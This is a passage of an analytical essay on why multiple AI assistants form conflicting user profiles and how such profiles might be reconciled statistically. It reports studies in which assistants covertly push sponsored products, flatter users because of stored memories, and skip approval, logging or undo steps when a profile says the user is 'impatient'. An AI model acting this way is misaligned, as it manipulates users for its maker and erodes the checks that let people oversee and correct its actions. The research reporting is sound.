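Zhu's team did not report how far its three main models agreed about each person, but Marengo and colleagues measured this for their Facebook users. With both years of posts combined, GPT-4o's and Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores correlated with each other at between 0.58 (neuroticism) and 0.83 (extraversion). The two models' combined scores correlated with the users' own answers at only 0.18 to 0.31. The two profiles of a user resembled each other much more than they resembled the user's self-description, which is a reason not to treat agreement between assistants as proof that a profile is accurate.

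Assistants' profiles can still conflict at these correlations. Suppose each assistant stores only whether a user is above or below the middle of the scale, and the scores follow bell curves. Two assistants then disagree about a share of users equal to arccos(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation between the two assistants' scores. That share is about 19% for extraversion and 30% for neuroticism, even though both models read the same posts.

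Models from one company can differ too. *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared GPT-4o with GPT-4o mini in a smaller study of 102 people. On the item "is outgoing, sociable", GPT-4o's average score differed by 0.7 points from the participants' own average on a five-point scale, while GPT-4o mini's almost matched it. An assistant could therefore start to describe its users differently after a routine model change, without any new evidence about them.

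### Preferences that vary with the setting

Mara's diet would produce two profiles even if both assistants had perfect rules and plenty of evidence, because what she eats depends on the setting. Economists long assumed that a person assigns a value to each option and picks the one with the highest value, whatever the alternatives. Simonson and Tversky tested this assumption in *Choice in Context* with 22 experiments, mostly on students. In one, 60 people chose between two microwave ovens, both 35% off, and another 60 chose from the same two plus a third that was 10% off.

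| Oven and regular price | Share choosing it from two | Share choosing it from three |
|---|---|---|
| Emerson, $110 | 57% | 27% |
| Panasonic I, $180 | 43% | 60% |
| Panasonic II, $200 | not offered | 13% |

Adding a third oven made the cheaper Panasonic more popular, apparently because it looked like a good deal next to the more expensive Panasonic. If everyone had a fixed ranking of the ovens, a third option could only have taken buyers away from the other two. The effect in this experiment was only just statistically significant.

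Options people saw earlier can also affect their choices, even when those options give no information about what the items are worth to them. Simonson and Tversky offered people gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or CDs. In later choices, each extra coupon meant giving up $10 in cash. Of the people who had first seen coupons at $5 each, 73% chose the gift with more cash, compared with 47% of those who had first seen them at $15.

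Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, turned these findings into a model. In outline, the value of an option x is a sum of two parts:

value of x = (its features, weighted according to options seen before) + (how it compares with the options on offer now)

"Context" in this work mainly means the set of options, whereas Mara's diet depends on whom she is with. Both kinds of context affect what an assistant learns, and the assistant partly determines the set of options. Suppose the booking assistant shows Mara a noodle bar and a good fish restaurant, and she picks the noodles. A rival app shows her the same two places plus a second fish restaurant with higher prices and worse reviews, and she picks the good fish restaurant. One app records that she likes cheap noodles and the other that she likes fish. Each app has recorded her choice accurately but hasn't stored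 the options she chose from.

How an assistant learns a person's preferences can also affect the profile it builds. Context influences people less when they state what they would pay than when they choose between options, a difference that *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice* sets out to explain. An assistant that asks Mara for her budget and one that watches which options she clicks could form different views of what she wants from the same evening out.

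Storing the setting alongside the preference would prevent many of these conflicts, but current memory systems often don't. When Yang and colleagues tested memory systems on long series of invented conversations, the systems often kept the facts about a topic but lost the context, date or source needed to interpret them.

### How profiles drift apart

Differences between profiles can grow because assistants influence the behaviour they learn from, as the work assistant did when it suggested lentils. If the coach meanwhile suggests chicken and Mara eats that too, the coach's record moves further from the work assistant's.

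Even identical assistants can form different profiles of the same person. Suppose two assistants each start with one vegetarian meal and one meat meal on record. Each suggests a vegetarian dish with a probability equal to the share of vegetarian meals in its record. Mara likes both kinds of food and eats whatever the assistant suggests, and the assistant adds the meal to its record. Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After ten meals with one assistant, every number of vegetarian meals from zero to ten is equally likely. After ten meals with each assistant, their counts will therefore differ by between three and four meals on average.

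Real users turn suggestions down, which limits the drift. If Mara disliked lentils, her refusals would make the work assistant's record more accurate. Drift should be strongest where she has no firm preference. It does less harm there, but each assistant still ends up with a high-confidence entry about something she hardly cares about.

Some evidence supports the separate steps of this loop. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested how a stored profile changes a model's answers. When a profile matching the user appeared directly before a question, inappropriate agreement with the user rose in all 14 models tested, by about 7 percentage points on average. Conversation that revealed something about a person raised it by about 2 points, even when the conversation came from a different person. If Mara asks two assistants whether plants give her enough protein for her training,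 the one with "vegetarian" on file may be more inclined to say yes. The gift coupon experiment is relevant to the next step because the options people had seen earlier changed what they chose later. Neither result shows how far a real user's profiles diverge over months.

Mara can also widen the difference without changing what she eats. After the work assistant suggests lentils a few times, she starts asking the coach about chicken instead, because it gives better answers. From then on, she mentions food to the work assistant only when she wants something vegetarian, so its entry looks better supported every week.

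## What a disagreement shows about error and misalignment

If the work assistant records Mara's birthday as 3 May and the coach records it as 5 May, at least one of them is wrong, because she has only one birthday. Anyone who sees both entries can tell this without knowing when she was born. The entries don't show which assistant is wrong, and both would be if her birthday were 4 May. Still, counting such conflicts gives a minimum for the number of errors in the two profiles.

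### The minimum number of errors

Take only the attributes that have one true value and that both profiles cover. Let d be the share of these on which the profiles conflict, and let e₁ and e₂ be the shares that each profile gets wrong. Every conflict involves at least one error, so

e₁ + e₂ ≥ d

and at least one profile is wrong on a share of d/2 or more. If two profiles conflict on 30 of 100 attributes, they have at least 30 errors between them, so one of them has at least 15. The errors may also be very uneven, with all 30 in one profile and none in the other.

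The exact total is

e₁ + e₂ = d + b + 2s

where b is the share of attributes on which both profiles have wrong but different values, and s is the share on which both have the same wrong value. Comparing the profiles gives d, but finding b and s takes knowledge of the truth about Mara.

The same reasoning works for more than two assistants. If k assistants each have a value for her birthday and the most common value appears m times, at least k − m of them are wrong. For example, if three assistants have three different values, at least two are wrong.

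An assistant can reason well and still store a wrong entry. When two assistants with similar estimates store opposite values, one entry is false even though both estimates may have been sensible. If they exchanged their estimates instead of their entries, they could sometimes correct each other.

The bound fails for preferences that depend on context. "Vegetarian" and "eats chicken and fish" count as a conflict between Mara's profiles, but each assistant was right about the meals it saw. Suppose that 20 of the 100 attributes depend on context and account for 12 of the 30 conflicts. The other 80 attributes then contain 18 conflicts, so one profile must have at least 9 errors in them, instead of at least 15 overall. Reading "vegetarian" as "vegetarian everywhere" would make it false, but the error count would then mostly measure how often assistants leave out the context. Habits that change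 over time cause the same problem unless both entries describe the same date.

Someone therefore has to sort the conflicts before counting them, and the entries often don't contain enough information to do that. The bound is most useful for facts like birthdays, allergies and employers.

### Why agreement proves little

Two assistants that make the same mistake agree with each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens when two models judge the same claims. For yes-or-no attributes, it becomes

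share on which both are wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two assistants' errors. Suppose each assistant is wrong about 10% of Mara's yes-or-no attributes.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Both wrong | Profiles conflict | Error rate the conflicts prove (d/2) | Wrong entries among those that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% | 9% | 1.2% |
| 0.56 | 6% | 8% | 4% | 6.6% |
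| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The profiles are equally inaccurate in every row, but they look more reliable as the assistants share more of their mistakes. If the errors are independent, an entry the assistants agree on has about a 1% chance of being wrong, down from 10% for any single entry. If the errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance is still about 7%.

The middle row uses a measured value. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), converts the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For these three models, the result is 3/2.12,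 or about 1.4.

Better models don't seem to solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other, compared with 33% and 13% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the two models. Assistants sold under different brands may therefore sometimes run on nearly the same model.

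Studies of other tasks also find that models tend to make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although at least one model was right on 98% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 15 models in a pool were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more than their pairwise correlation would predict.

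Choosing assistants from different model families may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. When Gorbett's team read the models' judgments from their internal activations, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models in a mixed pair accepted 8.9% of the false claims, against 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, the figure was slightly higher for mixed pairs than for same-family pairs.

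None of these tests asked models about a user, and assistants that see different parts of someone's life should share fewer errors than models answering the same exam question. However, in the comparison of GPT-4o and Gemini on Facebook posts described earlier, the models agreed with each other much more than with the users, which suggests that models also share errors when they judge people. Assistants can also make the same error because they see the same part of a person's life. Mara's work and booking assistants both have "vegetarian" because both know only her meals with colleagues, so a majority vote among her three assistants would make her a vegetarian. If all three read one common profile, they would share its errors too, and comparing the assistants would no longer reveal them.

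### What audits of data brokers found

Data brokers are an earlier example of companies that profile the same people separately. They infer people's characteristics largely from web browsing and sell the results to advertisers. Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, checked brokers' profiles against what members of an Australian survey panel had reported about themselves.

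| What the broker inferred | Average accuracy | Share expected without any profile |
|---|---|---|
| male | 42.3% | about 50% |
| male, aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% |
| interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The 14 brokers' accuracy for gender ranged from 25.7% to 62.7%, and on average they did worse than a coin toss. They did better on interests, though the test was generous. A person counted as interested in travel, for instance, after expressing a wish to travel at least once. Part of the problem was that people share devices. Accuracy for gender was 37.2% in households with children and 51.4% in those without. An assistant on a shared tablet could similarly mix Mara's requests with her flatmate's.

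The audit could find these errors because it had the panel members' own answers. Comparing brokers only with each other would have shown that many were wrong, but not that their average was below chance. The market did not correct the problem quickly. Neumann told The Record that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those his team had measured eight years earlier.

Assistants are probably more accurate than the brokers, because people talk to them directly. In *Is first- or third-party audience data more effective*, a later study of how to reach people who make IT purchasing decisions, Neumann and Tucker found that data an organisation had collected itself, or information about the context, outperformed the brokers' segments. The brokers' error rates therefore shouldn't be applied to assistants, but they show that several companies can sell profiles of the same people for years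 without the profiles becoming accurate.

### Three faults that can look the same

So far, a conflict has meant that an entry might be false. But assistants can also give conflicting advice for reasons that have little to do with what they believe. Suppose Mara asks for a place to have dinner with her sister. The work assistant suggests a noodle bar, and the booking assistant suggests a restaurant that costs €90 a head. The expensive suggestion could come from any of three faults:

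- A false belief about the user. The profile contains "likes fine dining", which the assistant inferred from a table Mara once booked for her boss.
- A right belief in the wrong setting. The profile correctly records that she takes clients to expensive restaurants, and the assistant applies this to her sister.
- An objective other than the user's interest. The restaurant pays the assistant's maker a commission. In other cases, the aim might be to keep the user talking for longer.

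Changing one thing at a time can help separate error from misalignment. Mara can correct the profile and repeat the request in a new chat, then again with memory switched off. Someone who knows which restaurants pay commission can also ask the assistant to choose between two equally suitable ones, only one of which pays. Answers vary between attempts, so each check needs several repetitions.

| Fault | After correcting the profile | With memory off | Two equally suitable restaurants, one paying |
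|---|---|---|---|
| false belief | the suggestion improves | the suggestion improves | no consistent favourite |
| right belief, wrong setting | nothing false to correct, but adding "with clients" may help | the suggestion improves | no consistent favourite |
| other objective | the bias usually remains | the bias usually remains | the paying one wins more often |

An assistant that makes the same suggestion after being corrected does not necessarily have a bad objective. The old belief may remain in a past chat or a connected app, or the model may still infer it from the conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that such inferences can override what the user has stated.

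A changed suggestion doesn't rule out a sales motive either. If Mara tells the booking assistant that she wants to spend less, it may switch to a cheaper restaurant that also pays commission. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that most models they tested favoured company incentives over the user's welfare, and that this behaviour varied with the user's inferred socioeconomic status. Correcting a profile can therefore change how an assistant sells while it still favours the company.

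The last check is the most informative about objectives. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran a version of it with 2,012 people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Each participant chose an e-book to keep, and the researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the marking was random, a tendency to push sponsored books could not come from a belief about what the reader would like. When a chatbot had instructions to promote sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page that placed them near the top. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the chatbot's rate only to 55.5%, a difference that may be due to chance.

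Only 22% of the people in the main persuasion group said they had noticed any bias. When the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), and fewer reported noticing bias (15%). The effects were similar across five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment shows what these models can do when a company tells them to sell, but it didn't measure how often deployed assistants receive such instructions.

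### When a true memory does harm

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, measured what happens when assistants apply true memories in the wrong setting. They gave six language models truthful memories about invented users through four systems. Three were frameworks for managing an assistant's memory, and the fourth was OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use tools. The researchers looked for three kinds of failure:

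- Leakage across domains, where a memory from one part of life affects an unrelated task, as when a private medical condition influences a work email.
- Sycophancy, where the model agrees with the user's beliefs although the task calls for an objective answer.
- Changed tool calls, where a memory such as "impatient" leads the agent to alter settings like logging, approval steps or the ability to undo an action.

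Sycophancy failures averaged 19.3% without memory and about 37.5% to 44.9% with it, depending on the memory system. (The paper's separate results for each model average slightly higher, at 39.8% to 45.1%.) Faulty tool calls rose from an average of 39% to between 61% and 76%. The results with OpenClaw's memory show how much the outcome depends on the model:

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy, without → with memory | Faulty tool calls, without → with memory |
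|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.0% | 2.5% → 8.5% | 28.6% → 37.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0% | 19.5% → 42.0% | 22.9% → 77.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.5% | 20.0% → 42.5% | 45.7% → 82.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.0% | 25.0% → 33.5% | 48.6% → 62.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.5% | 18.0% → 51.0% | 54.3% → 65.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.5% | 30.5% → 88.0% | 31.4% → 40.0% |

Two assistants with identical, accurate profiles of Mara could therefore still behave differently, and comparing the profiles would not reveal a problem. If one runs on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the entry "impatient with long explanations" might leave the first assistant's settings unchanged but lead the second to skip an approval step.

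These tests used situations designed to provoke failures, so the rates don't show how often people meet them in ordinary use. GPT-4o mini also judged every answer, including its own, so any consistent error in its judgments affects all the figures, but the increase in sycophancy appears in all six models. The researchers also added a filter between the memory and the model to reduce the influence of memories that don't suit the task. With OpenClaw and GPT-4o mini, it cut leakage from 27.0% to 3.5%. The filter left the stored memories unchanged, which fits the diagnosis that the problem was how the assistant used them.

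### Can several misaligned assistants serve a user well?

A user may gain from having several assistants even if each has its own objective, provided that those objectives differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue this with a game-theoretic model in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. Their main example is a doctor who consults AI systems made by different drug companies. Each system's objective combines good outcomes for patients with a bias toward its own company's drugs. Because one company's sale is another's loss, averaging the systems' objectives cancels these biases.

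The same can happen with two booking assistants, one paid by a noodle bar and the other by a fish restaurant. The invented numbers below show how much Mara and each assistant's maker would value each outcome, from 0 to 1.

| Where Mara eats | Value to Mara | Value to assistant A's maker | Value to assistant B's maker | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noodle bar | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
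| fish restaurant | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Neither maker shares Mara's interests, but the average of the two makers' interests matches hers exactly. Suppose the fish restaurant is better for her, but assistant A is steering her to the noodle bar. Assistant B's maker gains by advising her honestly, because she will then switch to B and eat at the fish restaurant. If the noodle bar were better for her, A's maker would have the same reason to be honest.

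In general, Collina's team assumes that some weighted average of the providers' objectives comes close to the user's own:

| Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

Here u(a, y) is the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) is its value to provider i. The weights wᵢ are not negative and add up to 1, c is a constant, and ε is the largest remaining difference. In one version of the model, the user tries all the assistants and picks the best one. Collina's team proves that in this case, once no provider can gain by changing its assistant, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant.

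The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the user is doing worse than that. Any provider could then win her over by switching to the most helpful assistant possible. If none of them does so, the switch wouldn't raise any provider's objective, so it wouldn't raise any weighted average of their objectives either. But one such average is within ε of her own objective for both outcomes, so it would have to rise if she gained more than 2ε from the switch, which is a contradiction. Mara doesn't need to know the weights, because the guarantee comes from the providers competing for her.

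There is some evidence that such averages exist. The researchers used 100 variants of a prompt as imperfect assistants to rate movies and ethical scenarios. The best weighted combination had an error 52% lower than the best single variant's on the ethical scenarios and over 70% lower on the movies. A simple average did poorly, and on movies it was worse than the best single variant. In simulated markets with up to six providers, adding a second provider was often enough to help the user considerably.

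The argument is weakest when providers share a bias. Suppose both booking assistants' makers also earn an extra 0.3 whenever Mara orders delivery instead of going out. Every weighted average of their objectives keeps that extra 0.3, so ε is at least 0.15, and under the theorem Mara could lose up to 0.3, which is more than the difference between the two restaurants. Engagement and subscription income create this kind of bias, because every provider may want more of both.

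Collina's team also considers providers that all try to match the user's wishes but miss at random. The argument for this case depends on the providers' mistakes being independent, which the studies of correlated errors give good reason to doubt. Even if the mistakes are independent, the guarantee can require many assistants. For 10 options and 10 possible states of the world, the team's formula gives 415 as the number of assistants needed to make the simple average accurate to within 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough in practice, but few people use more than a handful.

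The theorem also assumes that the user can tell which assistant serves her best, that she uses it optimally, and that providers fix their assistants' behaviour in advance. Mara can't punish an assistant for steering her if she doesn't notice, and most people in the e-book experiment didn't notice. The assumption of fixed behaviour fits less well when assistants update their memory and behaviour during use. The 2025 model has only one kind of user. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend it to many users with different wishes. They find that a similar guarantee holds for each user if providers can tailor their assistants to individuals, but can fail if each provider must offer everyone the same assistant. Separate user models can therefore help competition serve each user well.

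Competition can also make models misaligned, as *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found in experiments that optimised language models for market success. The paper notes that deceptive product descriptions often harm the public. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes how shopping platforms and sellers can exploit the same biases in a user's AI shopping agent without any agreement between them. The platforms adjust their rankings, and the sellers adjust their product descriptions. If Mara's second assistant has the same biases as her first, it will probably recommend the same product, and she will have no disagreement to alert her.

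## Merging profiles by weighing their sources

Suppose Mara lets a new assistant read her three existing profiles. It finds "vegetarian" twice and "eats chicken and fish" once, and it has to decide what to record. This is a problem of reconciliation, which means removing a conflict between user models by merging, correcting or restricting them. Merging works best for questions with one true answer, so take the question to be whether Mara is a vegetarian everywhere, at home as well as with colleagues. (Conflicts that have no single answer need different handling.)

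### Simple rules and where they fail

One rule is that **the newest entry wins**. It suits facts that change cleanly, such as a new employer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a similar operation in logic, belief revision, which treats new information as completely reliable. If a friend tells you that Rob has no children and Rob then mentions his child, you drop the old belief. The rule fails for Mara's diet. It would record her as a vegetarian at Thursday's team lunch, as a non-vegetarian that evening because of her chicken, and as a vegetarian again a week later. The rule also depends on what the dates mean. An assistant that rewrites its summary every night will always seem to have the newest entry, even if the evidence behind it is a year old.

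**Fixed priority.** The new assistant could rank its sources, for example by letting declared facts override inferred preferences, but a source can be reliable on one subject and unreliable on another. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky, 2026) presents a benchmark for this problem, in which five sources describe the same 30 days in an invented person's life: a long-term profile, a planner, a daily self-report, a log of payments and working hours, and a device that tracks sleep and activity. The self-reports overstate sleep, exercise and home cooking but understate work and social life, so an assistant that always believed the user would make errors in both directions. Relying on one source for every question gave about 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for choosing the best source for each question. Both methods received the sources'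 values directly, so no language model had to extract them from text.

**Majority vote.** Condorcet's jury theorem is the main argument for voting. If sources err independently and each is right more often than not, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. Three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. But Mara's work and booking assistants don't err independently, and together they outvote the coach.

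Sources can also be wrong for unrelated reasons and still agree. Taylor Ellis, one of the benchmark's invented people, cooked 52 of 92 meals at home, or 57%. The possible answers were under 40%, 40–69%, and 70% or more. Taylor's planner listed home cooking as a priority every day, the self-report gave a share of 72%, and the payment log showed food deliveries but no groceries or cooking. All three pointed to 70% or more. Only the long-term profile fell in the right range, partly by luck, since its figure of 68% came from the first 13 days of the month. The device recorded nothing about food, so majority vote chose 70% or more by three to one.

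**Best single source.** The assistant could instead use whichever source has been right most often on the question. For Mara's diet this would probably be the coach, which gives the right answer. But this rule ignores the other sources, so it can't correct the chosen source when it is wrong. In Taylor's case, the source that had been right most often on this question for other people was one of the three that were wrong.

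### Weighing each source by its errors

Bayesian fusion uses all the sources but gives each a weight that depends on its pattern of errors. A confusion matrix describes this pattern by listing, for each possible truth, how often the source gives each report. The following invented numbers cover the reports that Mara's assistants actually made:

| The truth about Mara | Work assistant reports "vegetarian" | Booking assistant reports "vegetarian" | Coach reports that she eats meat |
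|---|---|---|---|
| vegetarian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| not vegetarian | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The work and booking assistants are often wrong about people who aren't vegetarians, because plenty of meat-eaters order vegetarian food at team lunches. Suppose also that, before reading any profile, the new assistant gives a probability of 0.6 that Mara is not vegetarian. This starting probability is called the prior. Fusion multiplies the prior for each possible value v by the probability that each source s would give its report rₛ if v were true:

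P(v | reports) ∝ P(v) × ∏ₛ Cₛ[v, rₛ]

For Mara, this gives

- vegetarian: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.0162
- not vegetarian: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.1425

The probability that she is not vegetarian is 0.1425/(0.1425 + 0.0162), or about 90%, although two of the three assistants say she is.

This happens because the work assistant's report is only 1.8 times as likely if she is vegetarian as if she isn't (0.9/0.5), while the coach's report is 19 times as likely if she isn't. Since log 19 is about five times log 1.8, the coach's report counts for as much as about five reports like the work assistant's. Fusion is a weighted vote in which more informative reports get more weight.

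If the prior and the matrices are right, and the sources' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, this calculation gives the best possible guess, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. Mara's assistants don't meet the second condition. If the work and booking assistants watch exactly the same meals and draw the same conclusion from them, the second report adds nothing. Treating the two as one source gives

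- vegetarian: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.018
- not vegetarian: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.285

and a probability of about 94% that she is not vegetarian. If the two assistants share only some of their evidence, the answer should usually lie between 90% and 94%.

A four-point difference is too small to affect a dinner order, but the error grows with every copy. If six assistants all saw the same lunches and the formula counted each assistant separately, it would give a 54% chance that Mara is vegetarian, with no new meals as evidence. To avoid this, the new assistant needs the source of each entry, which is another reason for entries to keep a link to the original conversation.

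### Where the error rates come from

The numbers in Mara's matrices are invented, and a real assistant would have to estimate them. Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this in 1979, for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers that disagreed. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a "workhorse" of crowdsourcing, where many people label the same data and some are careless. The procedure needs no correct answers to start from:

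1. Guess the true answer to every question, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each source gives each report. This produces a confusion matrix for every source.
3. Use the matrices in the fusion formula to get better guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

One conflict about one person's diet is far too little data for this. A company could pool thousands of users' profiles, but it would need other companies' profiles of the same people. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the model also assumes each source behaves the same way throughout. An update to an assistant's language model could make the assistant's old matrix wrong.

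Shared evidence distorts the result more here than in the calculation for Mara. Suppose that, across many users, the work and booking assistants always agree because they watch the same meals. If the procedure assumes that their errors are independent, the best explanation for this agreement is that neither ever makes an error. It then treats every disagreement with the coach as the coach's mistake. The procedure would conclude with near certainty that Mara is a vegetarian and would rate the coach as unreliable.

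A modest number of correct answers can reduce this risk. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels of two language-model classifiers, and set the initial error rates from 400 human-labelled examples. It also assumed that each classifier is right more often than wrong. For user profiles, the equivalent would be a set of users who say what is true of them.

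### Testing the rules on five biased sources

The benchmark by Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky shows how much such labels can help. It has 480 invented people, 18 questions about each and four randomly generated versions, for a total of 34,560 instances. Each question has three or four possible answers. In each version, the researchers used 216 people and their true answers to train the methods that need training, then tested every method on 120 others. The rules for combining sources used answers that GPT-5.4 had extracted from each source separately. The prompted language models instead read all five sources as text and answered directly.

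| Method | Learned from people with known answers? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| most common answer to each question | yes | 57.1% |
| majority vote | no | 68.8% |
| best prompted model (Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a description of each source's biases) | no | 70.0% |
| best single source for each question | yes | 77.3% |
| Bayesian fusion | yes | 79.8% |
| Bayesian fusion that also estimates what kind of person it is dealing with | yes | 80.3% |

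Most of the benefit came from learning which source to trust, since full fusion scored only three points higher than the best single source. Fusion was also less sensitive to which model extracted the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced GPT-5.4, the best single source lost 2.3 points, while the two fusion methods lost less than one.

A third of the people in the benchmark have stable habits, a third change their habits during the month, and a third make statements that differ systematically from their behaviour. Majority vote was 16 points less accurate for the last group than for the first, while fusion was only 5 points less accurate.

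Fusion can find an answer that no source gave. In 6.8% of the test instances, none of the five sources gave the right answer when read directly. Majority vote was right in 6% of these cases, and the best fusion method was right in 54%. For example, if people usually plan more home cooking than they do, a confusion matrix can capture that "70% or more" in a planner often means 40–69% in practice.

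The gap between fusion and the prompted models is weaker evidence about language models than it seems, because fusion had learned from 216 people with known answers and the prompted models had seen none. GPT-5.4 still scored only 71.4% when it received the same extracted answers as fusion, so reading was not the main difficulty. Describing each source's biases in words raised the four models' scores by 0.8 to 5.9 points. Three worked examples per question helped more, raising GPT-5.4 from 68.9% to 75.4% in the one version where the researchers tried them. Newer models may have narrowed the gap further.

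Real users seldom supply such labels. Mara would have to record every meal accurately for a month to produce them for the question about home cooking. Her corrections to her profiles could serve as labels, but she can correct only the mistakes she notices. A company might instead recruit volunteers and apply the error patterns found in their data to everyone else. The group could be small, because fusion did nearly as well with 50 labelled people as with 216 (80.9% against 82.3%, with the sources' data read directly). Its score also fell by only 1.6 points on average when the amounts of distortion and missing data in the sources differed from those in training.

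Real people may not all err in the same direction, which is a harder problem. The benchmark's designers made everyone's self-reports overstate exercise. If Mara forgets to log half her runs, correcting her estimate with error rates learned from people who exaggerate would move it further from the truth. Yang, Schonlau and Sucholutsky list such personal biases among the things their invented data leaves out.

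Fusion also helps an assistant decide when to abstain, which means declining to answer or act because it has too little evidence about the user. It can abstain whenever the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers is too small. With limits tuned on separate people, the best fusion method answered 78.3% of the questions and got 85.3% of those right. GPT-5.4, asked to indicate when it should abstain, answered 95.4% and got 71.0% right. Abstaining can also withhold a correct answer. In Taylor's case, fusion's best guess was correct, but it abstained because the lead over the second-best answer was 0.30, below the limit of 0.39. That caution is worthwhile for a question about allergies, but it would be tiresome for every lunch order.

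### When attributes depend on one another

The attributes so far have been independent, but many constrain each other. A rule that merges those one at a time can produce a profile that no one could fit. Suppose three assistants have profiles of Jonas, another invented user. Leaving honey aside, he is vegan if and only if he avoids meat and fish and also avoids eggs and dairy.

| | Avoids meat and fish | Avoids eggs and dairy | Vegan |
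|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | yes | yes | yes |
| Assistant B | yes | no | no |
| Assistant C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each assistant's profile is consistent, but the majority profile describes Jonas as eating no animal products and not being vegan. An assistant that plans his meals from the first two entries would choose vegan food, while one that books restaurants from the last entry might pick a place with cheese in every dish.

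This is the discursive dilemma. It first attracted attention in law, where three judges can agree by majority that a contract forbade an action and that the defendant did it, yet find by majority that the defendant is not liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting, because no procedure that meets certain minimal conditions can guarantee consistent results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a later version by Dietrich and List. For attributes linked like those of Jonas, it considers rules that meet four conditions:

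- The rule accepts any combination of consistent profiles.
- The merged profile is consistent and has a value for every attribute.
- The value of each attribute depends only on the entries for that attribute.
- If all the profiles agree on an entry, the merged profile keeps it.

A rule meets all four conditions only if it copies one chosen assistant's profile in full and ignores the rest, which is the most extreme form of fixed priority.

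Dropping one of the conditions avoids the problem. The merged profile could leave "vegan" blank, or it could settle the first two attributes by vote and derive the third, which makes Jonas a vegan. Deriving the label seems sensible when the assistants inferred it from meals they observed. It would be a mistake if Jonas had told one of them, "I'm not vegan", because his statement would be better evidence than their inferences from his meals.

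Belief merging, a branch of logic and computer science, drops the third condition and compares whole profiles. In Konieczny and Pino Pérez's standard framework, the merged profile must satisfy the constraints that link the attributes. If the original profiles are compatible with each other and with the constraints, merging keeps everything in them. Rewording an entry without changing its meaning can't affect the result, and when two profiles conflict, neither gets priority.

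One way to meet these requirements is to list every consistent profile of Jonas, count how many entries the assistants would have to change in total to match each one, and choose the profile that needs the fewest changes.

| Possible Jonas | Changes for A | Changes for B | Changes for C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vegan | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| vegetarian who eats eggs or dairy | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
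| eats meat or fish but no eggs or dairy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
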